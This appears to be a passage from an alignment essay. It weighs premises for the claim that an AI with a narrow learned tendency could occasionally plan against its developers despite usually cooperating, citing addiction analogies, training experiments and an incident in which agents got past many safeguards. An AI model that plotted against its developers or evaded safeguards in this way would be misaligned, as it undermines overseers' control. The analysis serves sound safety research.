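If all five are true, such an AI could sometimes plan competently against its developers' wishes, even though it usually cooperated.

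The addiction cases support the first premise reasonably well, though we often can't be sure how sincere a person's resolution was. The second premise is plausible because Dave could hardly have had a separate ability for persuading his parents to let him in. Training experiments support part of the third premise by showing that a model can learn a tendency that conflicts with later instructions, though mostly in small models and artificial tasks. The fifth premise is easy to believe because the agents in the Hugging Face incident got past many safeguards.

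The fourth premise is the weakest. AI agents can plan, but it doesn't follow that a narrow tendency can direct their planning. Cravings and resolutions can both influence what a person does next, perhaps because the brain scores all kinds of thoughts on one scale of valence. A language model may have no such scale. Its bad tendency could be closer to the beaver's response to running water, which works only in situations like those in which it developed.

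The value signal that Xu and colleagues found is one possible common scale, but they only measured how it related to getting answers right. Researchers could train a model to have a narrow tendency and then give it unfamiliar tasks that offered ways to satisfy that tendency. The fourth premise would be much easier to accept if the signal rose when the model's reasoning reached a promising way to satisfy the tendency, and if suppressing the signal stopped the model from searching for such ways without making it worse at other planning.
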